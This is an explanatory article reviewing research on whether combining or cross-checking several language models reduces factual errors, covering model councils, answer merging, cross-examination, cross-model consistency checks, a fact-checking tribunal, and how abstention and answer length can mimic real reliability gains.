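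Web search gave the single model much of the same improvement at a far lower cost. It lowered the model's rate of unsupported claims from 16.7% to 12.1% and raised the study's cost index from 0.50 to 0.52. The council without search reached 10.7% with an index of 1.65. When both the single model and the council could search, the council's advantage shrank from 6.0 percentage points to 3.2.

### When the merging model rejects the right answer

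The April version includes a formula for how often all three experts would hallucinate at once. If each model is wrong with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the limit is:

p³ + 3ρp(1 − p)

With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.38, this gives 19%, barely below the rate for one model. But the same two numbers give a much lower limit of about 10%, because all three models can't be wrong more often than any two of them are, and two models are both wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). So when one model makes an error, at least one of the others should be right about half the time or more, though the merging model still has to identify which one.

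It often failed to. Wu and colleagues classified 100 of the council's wrong answers:

| Cause | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One expert was right, but the other two agreed on a wrong answer | 41% |
| The drafts contained what was needed, but the merging model introduced an error | 26% |
| All the experts gave the same false answer | 19% |
| None of the experts knew enough | 14% |

In about two thirds of these failures, the drafts contained the right answer or enough information to work it out. Most of them happened because the merging model chose the majority's answer, as a vote would have. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often the council chose a correct answer that only one model had given.

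### A different council in September

The September version tests a new system, Standard Council, which merges answers in two steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write an answer. Grok 4.6 then acts as an analyst and turns the three answers into structured notes. The notes contain each claim and which candidate made it, the points of agreement and disagreement, the calculations, the named sources and an outline. In a separate call, Grok 4.6 writes the final answer using only the question and these notes.

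Under the instructions, the analyst must keep useful contributions that only one candidate made, explain why it excludes unsupported ones, and not treat agreement as proof. The notes are saved, so a reader can trace a figure in the final answer back to the candidate that supplied it.

Wu and colleagues ran the system on 100 research tasks from the DRACO benchmark, again without web search. They compared it with each candidate alone and with direct merging, which skips the analyst's notes. A DeepSeek model graded the answers out of 100. The scores below, except the council's, are calculated from the published differences.

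| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard Council | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.51 |
| Direct merging | 69.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.64 |

The council scored 0.47 points higher than Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, so the test found no clear difference between them. On the 55 hardest tasks, the council led by 0.05 points. Using Claude alone would have saved four of the five model calls. As with voting, the council is more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since it scored 5 points above the candidates' average.

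The council's overall lead over direct merging comes entirely from tasks on which the two methods may not have used the same models. Across all 100 tasks, the council scored 1.87 points higher, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.48. But on the 68 tasks where the model labels returned by the companies' servers matched, direct merging scored 1.69 points higher, with an interval from 0.62 to 2.80. The council must therefore have led by about 9.4 points on the other 32 tasks. The 68-task analysis was exploratory, and Wu and colleagues say that measuring the effect of the analyst's notes would take a separate controlled experiment.

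### What the research benchmark rewards

*DRACO* (2026), which Perplexity built, contains 100 tasks adapted from requests to its research product. Experts helped write a separate list of criteria for each task, with an average of 39.3 criteria. About half (20.5) concern factual accuracy, 8.6 the breadth and depth of the analysis, 5.6 the presentation and 4.8 the citations. Each criterion has a weight, and the score for a task is:

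100 × total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

Scores below 0 count as 0. Suppose a task asks for a history of the Forth Bridge. An answer earns 10 points for the year 1890, 10 for naming the two engineers, 5 for a comparison with the Tay Bridge and 5 for citing a primary source. An answer that does everything except cite a source scores 25 out of 30, or 83%. Mentioning the whistling riveter doesn't lower that score unless a criterion penalises unsupported claims.

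On average, 20.1 of the 20.5 factual criteria reward a statement that the answer should contain, and only 0.4 subtract points for something it shouldn't. An answer that wrongly gives the year as 1887 misses the same 10 points as one that gives no year. This resembles accuracy scoring on short questions, where a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention. Across all four categories, about one criterion in ten is negative, and some of those penalise unsupported claims. But the judge in Wu and colleagues' test couldn't search, so it could recognise a fabrication only from its own knowledge or the list of criteria.

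The HaluEval test measured the share of an answer's claims that had no support, which is close to factual precision. DRACO mostly measures how much of the expected content an answer includes, which is closer to recall, along with how well it analyses and presents that content. The September result doesn't contradict the spring one, because a council could reduce unsupported claims without covering more of what experts expect. It doesn't confirm the spring result either, because the models, merging method and grading also changed, and Wu and colleagues leave checking the answers against outside sources as a separate task.

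Systems can rank differently on factuality and reasoning. *DREAM* (2026), a method for evaluating AI research systems, gave Tongyi Deep Research 55.1 for factuality and 45.5 for reasoning, while LangChain's Open Deep Research scored 44.6 and 57.3.

Perplexity designed DRACO for systems that search the web, and some of its tasks include instructions to fetch particular documents. Wu and colleagues' models had to answer from memory. This makes DRACO a demanding test of recall here, but it also means the models can earn credit on the citation criteria for naming sources they can't open.

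Perplexity's own results on the benchmark are for a different kind of product, its Deep Research system, which scored 70.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the base model. The same model scored 59.8% with ordinary search and coding tools. The company credits the way its system organises the work. Both scores come from one base model, so the difference isn't evidence for councils. Perplexity did make the test harder for itself by drawing tasks from requests whose earlier answers had displeased users, and by sending a task back for revision if its own system scored above 90%. The 70.5% can't be compared with Standard Council's 70.98, because Perplexity's judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, while Wu and colleagues used a different judge that gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 4.

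### What the merged answers kept

Wu and colleagues used DRACO's criteria to track what happened to content that only one candidate supplied. For each of the 3,519 positive criteria, they counted how many candidates fulfilled it and checked whether the council's answer did too. An answer fulfilled a criterion if it scored at least 3 out of 4 on it.

| Candidates that fulfilled the criterion | Criteria | Also fulfilled by the council |
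|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% |

When all three models left out an expected fact, the council's final answer almost never included it, because merging draws on what the drafts already contain.

Added up across the rows, the council fulfilled about 2,305 criteria (66%), more than the candidates' average of 2,113 (60%). A merger that kept every useful contribution would have fulfilled 2,586 (73%). Most of the shortfall came from the 419 criteria that only one candidate had fulfilled, of which the council missed 205.

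Direct merging met even fewer of the criteria that only one candidate had met, 43.7% compared with the council's 51.1%. The analyst's notes may have helped the council keep useful details, although the two methods didn't always receive the same model labels.

The higher figure doesn't show that the council was better at recognising which single-draft claims were true. Deciding by coin toss whether to keep each claim would preserve about half of the true ones and half of the false ones. The criteria mostly list content an answer should contain, so they don't measure how many false single-draft claims each method let through. Direct merging would be more discerning than the council if it kept 44% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, but only more selective if it kept 44% of both. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to extract the claims that appear in only one draft,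 check them against outside sources and report how many true and false ones each method kept.

### Choosing a draft instead

A system can also pick the best draft and return it unchanged. This can't introduce new errors, but it keeps any false claims in the chosen draft and loses any facts found only in the others.

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared four ways of choosing among drafts by five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simplest, GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked one. In the other three, GPT-4o mini ranked the drafts, an agent scored them against a list of criteria, or agents defended them in a debate before GPT-4o chose the winner. GPT-4o then compared the chosen answers on 270 questions.

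The simple choice won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%. Four equally good methods would each have won about 25% of the time. On factual questions the simple choice won 79.0% of the time, and its advantage persisted when the drafts disagreed most. The debate used about two and a half times as many tokens as the simple choice.

GPT-4o probably had a large influence on this result, because it picked the simple method's entry from five drafts and then judged the final answers. A model that prefers a draft once is likely to prefer it again. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 68.4% of the time. Each question had a researched reference answer, but the main measure was which answer the judge preferred, not how many false claims it contained.

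Kaushal and Singh suggest that deliberation fails partly because combining several answers loses information. Their experiment can't test this explanation, because all three of the elaborate methods return one of the original drafts. It does support a stricter comparison for merging methods, in which a council should have to beat a capable model that reads the same drafts and picks one.

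## Does it help to have a second model check the first?

A checker starts with one finished answer and has to find and repair any errors in it. It can use only what it learned in training, or compare the answer with evidence such as a document or search results.

### Finding errors and repairing them

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. A checker accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, and the system withholds everything the checker rejects. Users then get 54 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, rises from 20 to 34, but users get 6 fewer right answers. Finding errors doesn't add right answers, so to end up with more than 60, the system would have to correctly answer more than 6 of the 26 questions whose answers were rejected.

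Models may be much better at correcting errors than at finding them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) supports this, provided the model knows where the error is. The clinical correction test fits this finding, since the stronger models removed many of their false claims once they had a list of them.

### Can a model check its own answer?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Results from search engines, calculators or running code did help. A later survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found no fair demonstration of unaided self-correction except in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

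A model might miss its own errors because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply contained the same statement, it simply stopped there. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

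blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Examples written by reasoning models contain many such corrections, so models trained on them should be less affected.

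A separate checker avoids this blind spot because it reads the answer as someone else's text. But real errors are much harder to catch than planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made naturally in mathematics and factual answers, and presented them as coming from outside. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them. A fresh copy of the same model is therefore unlikely to catch most of the mistakes in an answer.

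### Cross-examination

Questions may reveal more than a simple request to check. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, borrowed the idea of cross-examination from law courts. One model, the examiner, questions the model that made a claim:

1. The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the other model answers one at a time.
2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns.
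3. The examiner decides whether the original claim is correct.

In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the model answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

The table shows ChatGPT's claims on four sets of factual questions before and after another copy of ChatGPT examined them. That copy examined each claim three times, and the system withheld any claim it rejected at least twice. The figures are per 100 claims, calculated from the published scores and rounded.

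| Questions | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong / withheld |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 81 / 19 | 79 / 5 / 17 |
| TriviaQA | 77 / 23 | 74 / 4 / 22 |
| Natural Questions | 53 / 47 | 46 / 11 / 43 |
| PopQA | 46 / 54 | 39 / 9 / 53 |

Cross-examination caught 76% to 84% of the wrong claims, while asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught only 18% to 36%. The same model made and examined the claims, so this large improvement isn't evidence for using a second model. When ChatGPT examined claims by a different model, the smaller LLaMA-7B, it caught 74% to 77% of the wrong ones, which is no better.

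Repeating the examination accounts for part of the benefit. When GPT-3 examined its own claims on Natural Questions, one examination caught 67% of the wrong claims, and a majority vote over three examinations caught 77%. Each examination involved about seven questions, and Cohen and colleagues didn't compare the method with a vote that used as many model calls.

Cross-examination can expose a false claim only if the model's other answers conflict with it. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and answered eight again when asked how many there are. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the other model had answered at least one of the examiner's questions wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model can hold false beliefs that are consistent with one another.

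### Comparing each sentence with other models' answers

A different model may not share those beliefs. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, use this idea in a system called Finch-Zk. "Zero-knowledge" here means that the system uses no outside sources. It both finds and repairs errors:

1. Several models answer reworded versions of the question, usually producing ten answers in total.
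2. A judge model compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the ten. A sentence scores 0 if the other answer supports it, 1 if the other answer contradicts it and 0.5 if there isn't enough information to tell.
3. A program takes a weighted average of the ten scores and flags sentences with middling or high averages.
4. Another model rewrites the flagged sentences, then revises the whole answer using the other answers as a guide.

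Suppose an answer says that the Forth Bridge opened in 1887. If eight of ten other answers contradict this and two don't mention the year, the sentence scores (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.9, with equal weights. A made-up sentence about a whistling riveter would score 0.5 if no other answer mentioned him, but so would a true detail that no other answer included. Models that merge answers also have difficulty telling these two cases apart.

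Goel, Schwartz and Qi tested detection on FELM, a set of 847 responses in which people had labelled the errors. In this table, precision is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong sentences that the checker flagged. F1 combines the two. SelfCheckGPT is an earlier method that compares an answer with further samples from a single model.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
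|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 from memory | 64% | 24% | 35% |
| GPT-4 with retrieved sources | 63% | 39% | 48% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 41% | 54% | 47% |
| Finch-Zk | 46% | 53% | 49% |

Finch-Zk found about twice as many errors as GPT-4 did from memory, but more than half of the sentences it flagged were correct. These false alarms are a particular concern because Finch-Zk rewrites the sentences it flags.

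Mixing models made only a small difference to detection. When all ten samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the F1 for sentences fell from 49.2% to 48.5%, and the F1 for whole responses fell from 65.1% to 62.0%. Changing the judge model to Llama 4 Scout had a much larger effect, raising the F1 for whole responses to 76.3%.

The repair test used GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. Finch-Zk raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. Without the samples from other models, Claude's accuracy stayed at 71.7%. This is some evidence that different models help with repair, but Claude's gain is only eight questions out of 198. The results also varied with the number of samples, from 69.7% with three to 78.8% with twenty.

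The judges' scores for whole responses rose much more, but they are less reliable. After repair, a judge with access to the reference explanations marked 91% of Llama's responses as accurate, although only 77% gave the right option. At least 14% of responses were therefore marked accurate despite a wrong final answer.

People also preferred the repaired answers for 42 of 50 everyday questions, but those answers were about 50% longer than the originals, so the preference may partly reflect the extra detail. Finding and repairing errors in Claude's answers cost about 40 times as much as producing the answers, or about 12 times as much in a version with three samples.

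### Why a strong model's errors are harder to catch

A model that checks answers from memory is limited by what it knows and by how convincing the errors are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

Checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so its wrong answer looks sound.

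A checker this lenient may not be worth using. Suppose a strong model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 17% of the wrong ones. It will withhold four right answers and about three wrong ones, so the net score will fall slightly.

Difficult questions cause the opposite error, in which the checker rejects a right answer. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they may reject a right answer because their own is wrong. On hard problems, the checker's own solution was wrong in 39% of the wrongful rejections.

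Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers, but extra ability helped little on the hardest problems. When the answers came from strong models, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Even the most capable checker available may therefore miss a strong model's errors.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that having a model from another family check a model's answers often helped more than having the model check its own. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families.

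Giving the checker a narrower task may also help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the steps where several agents' reasoning diverges and has an auditor model compare only those steps. The researchers also trained the auditor on cases where the majority was wrong. The system scored up to 5 points higher than a majority vote and up to 3 points higher than an ordinary judge model. But the tests were mathematics problems and MMLU exam questions, and a factual answer such as a date may contain no reasoning steps to compare.

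### A fact-checking test with the evidence supplied

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave every system the same evidence so that differences in search couldn't affect the results. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Each system had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The evidence for each claim usually consisted of eight passages, some written by annotators for that claim and the rest taken from other claims on similar subjects.

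The simplest system was a single judge, which read the packet and gave a verdict. Another asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took a vote. The most elaborate was a procedure called the Tribunal, which divides the work into roles:

1. An advocate and a challenger separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation from the evidence.
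2. A program checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites.
3. An auditor reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show, and decides what each one establishes.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's and no other rule blocks it.
5. The program derives the verdict from the admitted findings, or abstains if there are none. A model then writes an explanation.

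The quotation check prevents the models from inventing evidence. Hiding the proposed meaning from the auditor should stop it from just agreeing. The Tribunal can also serve as a second stage, in which its verdict replaces the single judge's unless it abstains.

The models were Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion (9B) and 27 billion (27B) parameters, Gemma 4 31B, and a Nemotron model. The table shows the main results. A decision is any verdict other than "not enough information".

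| System | Right, out of 300 | Decisions | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma judge | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |
| Tribunal, 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% |
| 9B judge, with Tribunal verdicts replacing its own | 195 | – | – |

The larger judge did worse mainly because it left so many claims undecided. One claim was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't include the men's names. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the human fact-checkers had, while the 27B judge answered that there wasn't enough information.

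This doesn't show that larger models are worse at reading evidence. The team developed the prompts with the 9B model, used compressed versions of all the models and switched off extended reasoning. The prompt also asked for evidence for the whole claim, so the 27B judge was arguably following its instructions more strictly.

The Tribunal also abstained too often. Six versions with different models in the roles got between 153 and 164 claims right on their own. The version with 9B in every role abstained on 132 claims, and the single 9B judge got 63 of those right. Most abstentions happened because the auditor classified the quotations as neither supporting nor refuting the claim. Some came from the program's rules. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three of the single judges refuted it. Every version of the Tribunal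 abstained because the claim didn't state a period, which a rule required for numerical comparisons.

As a second stage, the 9B Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, a net gain of nine claims. The vote of five gained a net ten with a similar amount of computation. Neither gain is large, since changing the order of the passages altered whether the system was right on 8% of the claims. Unlike a vote, the Tribunal records the quotations behind each verdict, but nobody assessed whether they justified it.

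### Why the auditor mattered most

The Tribunal's results depended mainly on which model acted as auditor. Versions with the same auditor had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the findings. Versions with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes had the same outcome on only 72% to 75%.

This happens because the proposers can only put forward quotations, which the program checks are genuine, so the verdict depends on how the auditor reads them. Given quotations from the same 9B proposers, a 9B auditor admitted 106 supporting findings and a 27B auditor admitted only 68. Each auditor was as willing to decide as the same model had been when judging alone.

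An auditor from another model family didn't make the verdicts more reliable, although Pavlíček and colleagues had expected it to. They looked at claims that the 27B judge had got wrong and on which a Tribunal with 27B proposers reached a verdict. With a Gemma auditor, 32 of 59 verdicts were wrong, compared with 24 of 52 with the 27B Qwen auditor. The difference is within the margin of error.

This seems to be because the Gemma and 27B Qwen models already made similar mistakes as single judges. Their error consistency (agreement beyond chance) was 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the two sizes of Qwen. Gemma and the 27B Qwen were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

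*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found an advantage for checking across families, but in the Tribunal study the largest gain came from pairing a cautious model with a more decisive one from the same family. The difference in tasks may explain why the findings differ. Adding Tribunal verdicts from 27B proposers and a 9B auditor raised the 27B judge from 156 right answers to 186. But the 9B judge had reached 186 alone, in about a third of the time that one such Tribunal hearing took.

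### Checks that withhold instead of correcting

The same limits seem to apply in software that processes records. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* examined six reliability layers and found that voting and self-correction didn't recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Fixed checks in ordinary code did better than paid models.

The article recommends tracking yield as well as accuracy, and improving the first extraction step before adding more checks. For example, if a model extracts 80 of 100 records correctly, a perfect filter can raise accuracy to 100% by removing the 20 wrong ones, but only 80 usable records remain. Where possible, replacing the model with a database lookup can avoid these errors.

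### What outside evidence adds

Evidence helps a checker both find and correct errors, because it can reveal a mistake that the checker shares and supply the fact needed to fix it. In the FELM results, giving GPT-4 retrieved sources raised the share of wrong sentences it caught from 24% to 39%, with almost no change in precision. Asking it to reason step by step without sources raised the share to only 30%.

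Finch-Zk reached a slightly higher F1 than GPT-4 with sources, so comparing many answers can sometimes make up for having no sources. But Finch-Zk used newer models and many more calls, so this comparison is a poor test of whether other models can replace a source.

Giving a model evidence has usually been a cheaper way to improve the answers themselves than adding more models. In the spring council test, for instance, web search gave a single model most of the council's improvement at a small fraction of the extra cost. In the Tribunal study, where the packet already included the evidence, a second stage of checking improved the answers only about as much as asking the same model again.

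A second model can also check evidence. In Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), five small models searched for passages, answered and cited their sources. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged whether each cited passage supported the answer, and a fixed rule used those judgements to decide when to overrule the most popular answer. The post reports 91 fixes and 12 new mistakes. The checker was far more capable than the five models, so some of the gain may come from its ability rather than the division of work.

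Such a check measures only faithfulness. In Grainulation's example, a passage that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia would still support the answer "Sydney". Models may also treat irrelevant passages as evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated their test with only passages written for other claims, the 9B judge still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims and the 9B Tribunal on 38. Many of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because some passages were relevant by chance or because the models already knew the answer. But one claim said that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and the Tribunal marked it as refuted by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the program's check.

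More searching doesn't always find better evidence either. In an earlier test by the same team, a 9B judge read eight passages retrieved from archived web pages and was right on 50 of 100 claims. After a further search and a second verdict, it was right on the same 50 claims.

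## How can a real gain in reliability be told from a change in answer style?

A system can make fewer false statements by getting more facts right or by making fewer or less definite claims. If three models give different dates for the opening of the Forth Bridge, a system that combines their answers may decline to answer, leave the year out, write "in the late nineteenth century" or hedge with "perhaps 1889, though accounts differ". Each of these responses lowers the risk of a false statement without requiring the system to work out the date.

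Judge models may also give an answer a higher score for its length, layout or tone, even if its facts are no better.

### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose a single model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains from 10. A combined system gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains from 35. The hallucination rate falls from 75% (30 wrong out of the 40 not answered correctly) to 22% (10 out of 45), and the net score (right minus wrong) rises from 30 to 45.

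To find out whether the system corrected anything, researchers have to follow each question from one system to the other. This is one set of moves that gives those totals:

| Single model | Combined: right | Combined: wrong | Combined: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 wrong | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 abstained | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Here the combined system didn't correct a single answer. It only withheld 25 of the single model's answers, 20 of which were wrong. A different set of moves gives exactly the same totals:

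| Single model | Combined: right | Combined: wrong | Combined: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 45 | 2 | 13 |
| 30 wrong | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 10 abstained | 2 | 0 | 8 |

This system corrected eight of the single model's wrong answers and correctly answered two questions that the single model had left blank, so it produced ten right answers that the single model didn't have. It also damaged two of the single model's right answers and withheld more right answers than the first system did.

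The single model could also abstain more often. To abstain from 35 questions, it would have to withhold 25 more answers, ideally those in which it has the least confidence. The result depends on how many of those 25 are wrong:

| Answers the single model withholds | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at random (average result) | 43.3 | 21.7 | 38% | 21.7 |
| 10 right, 15 wrong | 50 | 15 | 30% | 35 |
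| 5 right, 20 wrong | 55 | 10 | 22% | 45 |
| 2 right, 23 wrong | 58 | 7 | 17% | 51 |

Withholding answers at random would cut the hallucination rate by about half but lower the net score. If the single model's confidence could be used to identify 20 wrong answers among the 25, the model would match the combined system without other models. The combined system has an advantage only if the single model's confidence identifies fewer than 20.

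### Comparing systems that answer equally often

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mathematics of this trade-off to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should decline to decide. Researchers in this tradition report coverage together with risk, the share of a system's answers that are wrong. In the example, the single model has 90% coverage and 33% risk, while the combined system has 65% coverage and 15% risk.

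Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, argue for comparing models' error rates at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may be no better than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right, because the second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

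Zhang and colleagues also split the change in wrong answers into its causes:

wrong after = wrong before − repaired + damaged − wrong answers withheld

For the two systems above, this gives 10 = 30 − 0 + 0 − 20 and 10 = 30 − 8 + 2 − 14. The formula assumes that the single model answered every question. If it abstained on some, the formula must also add the new system's wrong answers to those questions.

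The researchers used this method to compare models trained to abstain with their own starting models, each of which withheld its least confident answers until both answered the same share of questions. TruthRL, one such training method, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives nothing for abstentions. Across three small models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL-trained models declined to answer were ones the starting model had got wrong. The starting model did just as well (84.6%) when it used semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among its own samples, to decide which answers to withhold.

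TruthRL still had a lower error rate, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because the training had improved its answers. Two other methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, did worse than the starting model at equal coverage. R-Tuning's error rate was 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the starting model, and UCPO's was 32.0%, compared with 24.6%.

A method can consistently reduce wrong answers while correcting almost none of them. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item and answer only if the average rating was at least 0.9. On TruthfulQA's 817 multiple-choice questions, this lowered the share of wrong answers from 13.1% to 8.9%, averaged over 11 models, or by about 34 answers per model. Each model abstained from about 100 questions, but had answered only 31% of those incorrectly with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Withholding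 those 31 or so wrong answers accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Abstaining from the same number of questions at random would have lowered the share of wrong answers to about 11.5%, achieving nearly two fifths of the improvement.

Counting right answers is a quick check for a real gain, because withholding answers can't raise the count. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a model with and without a software harness for research work. On one set of questions, the harness lowered coverage from 84% to 63% and the error rate among answers from 52% to 10%. By those figures, right answers rose from about 41 to 56 per 100 questions, so the harness must have produced at least 15 new right answers per 100. A fall in right answers is harder to interpret, because a system may correct some answers and withhold others, as the second table shows.

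Combining models can improve accuracy at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system built from several fine-tuned versions of one base model. When it answered 80% of the questions in CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it was 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than the best single-model method at the same coverage. When the researchers replaced the passages, the share of questions it answered fell from 47.6% to 3.6%, so it abstained mainly when it lacked the evidence. Because the versions shared a base model, the result doesn't show what models from different developers would add.

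A comparison at equal coverage also depends on the single model's confidence measure. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 80% of a set of science questions. Its error rate was 36.9% when it withheld the answers whose words had the lowest average probability, but 27.1% when it rated its own answers and withheld the lowest-rated. On TruthfulQA, the same self-rating gave an error rate of 39.5%, worse than the 37.5% from summing the log-probabilities. A combined system could therefore seem better just because the single model used a poor confidence measure.

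Withholding answers at random leaves the error rate among the remaining answers unchanged on average, so a comparison with random withholding shows how informative a confidence measure is. *Safety-Flag* (2026) made this comparison in content moderation. When each of six models judged only half of the items, choosing that half by confidence instead of at random lowered the error rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

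### Fewer claims

The same problem affects long answers, because shortening them can make them more precise. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. Asking for the shorter biography therefore cut the share of unsupported claims from 9.5% to 5.5% without changing the model.

They tested three explanations. If early errors led to later ones, a false first sentence should make the rest of a biography less accurate. They altered the facts in the first sentence and let the model continue, but precision in the later sentences barely changed (91.2%, compared with 90.8% for the original). If length itself caused errors, a section on someone's career should become less accurate after a longer section on their early life, but its precision stayed above 92%.

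The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. Zhao and colleagues compared biographies with 400 words on one part of a person's life to biographies with 200 words on each of two parts. Over the same parts and the same total length, precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model split its words between two parts. When it had to keep writing about one part, it added less reliable details.

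A rule that keeps only the claims shared by at least two drafts shortens answers in a similar way. In the earlier example, with three drafts, 20 shared claims and 20 unshared ones, each draft would contain about 27 claims, 86% of them true. Keeping only the shared claims raises precision to 95% but adds no true claim that the draft lacked. To test whether agreement between models helped, researchers would have to compare those 20 claims with the 20 to which a single model assigned the highest confidence.

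In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested how much answer length could affect a faithfulness score. They gave one model the same 50 questions and documents each time and changed only the length instruction. A judge model scored the share of claims in each answer that the documents supported.

| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
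|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| No length given | 62 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Answer in detail | 249 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Levy and colleagues adjusted the scores by estimating how faithfulness changed with the logarithm of length across all 150 answers and removing that trend. The detailed answers then moved from last place to first.

The experiment is good evidence that length can determine the outcome of a comparison, but weaker evidence that the detailed answers were more faithful. Faithfulness is already measured as a share of claims, so additional claims lower it only if they are less reliable than the others. The adjustment for length also applied the same trend to every answer, although length and faithfulness were almost uncorrelated among answers to the first two instructions. Comparing equal numbers of claims avoids the need to choose a formula for the effect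 of length.

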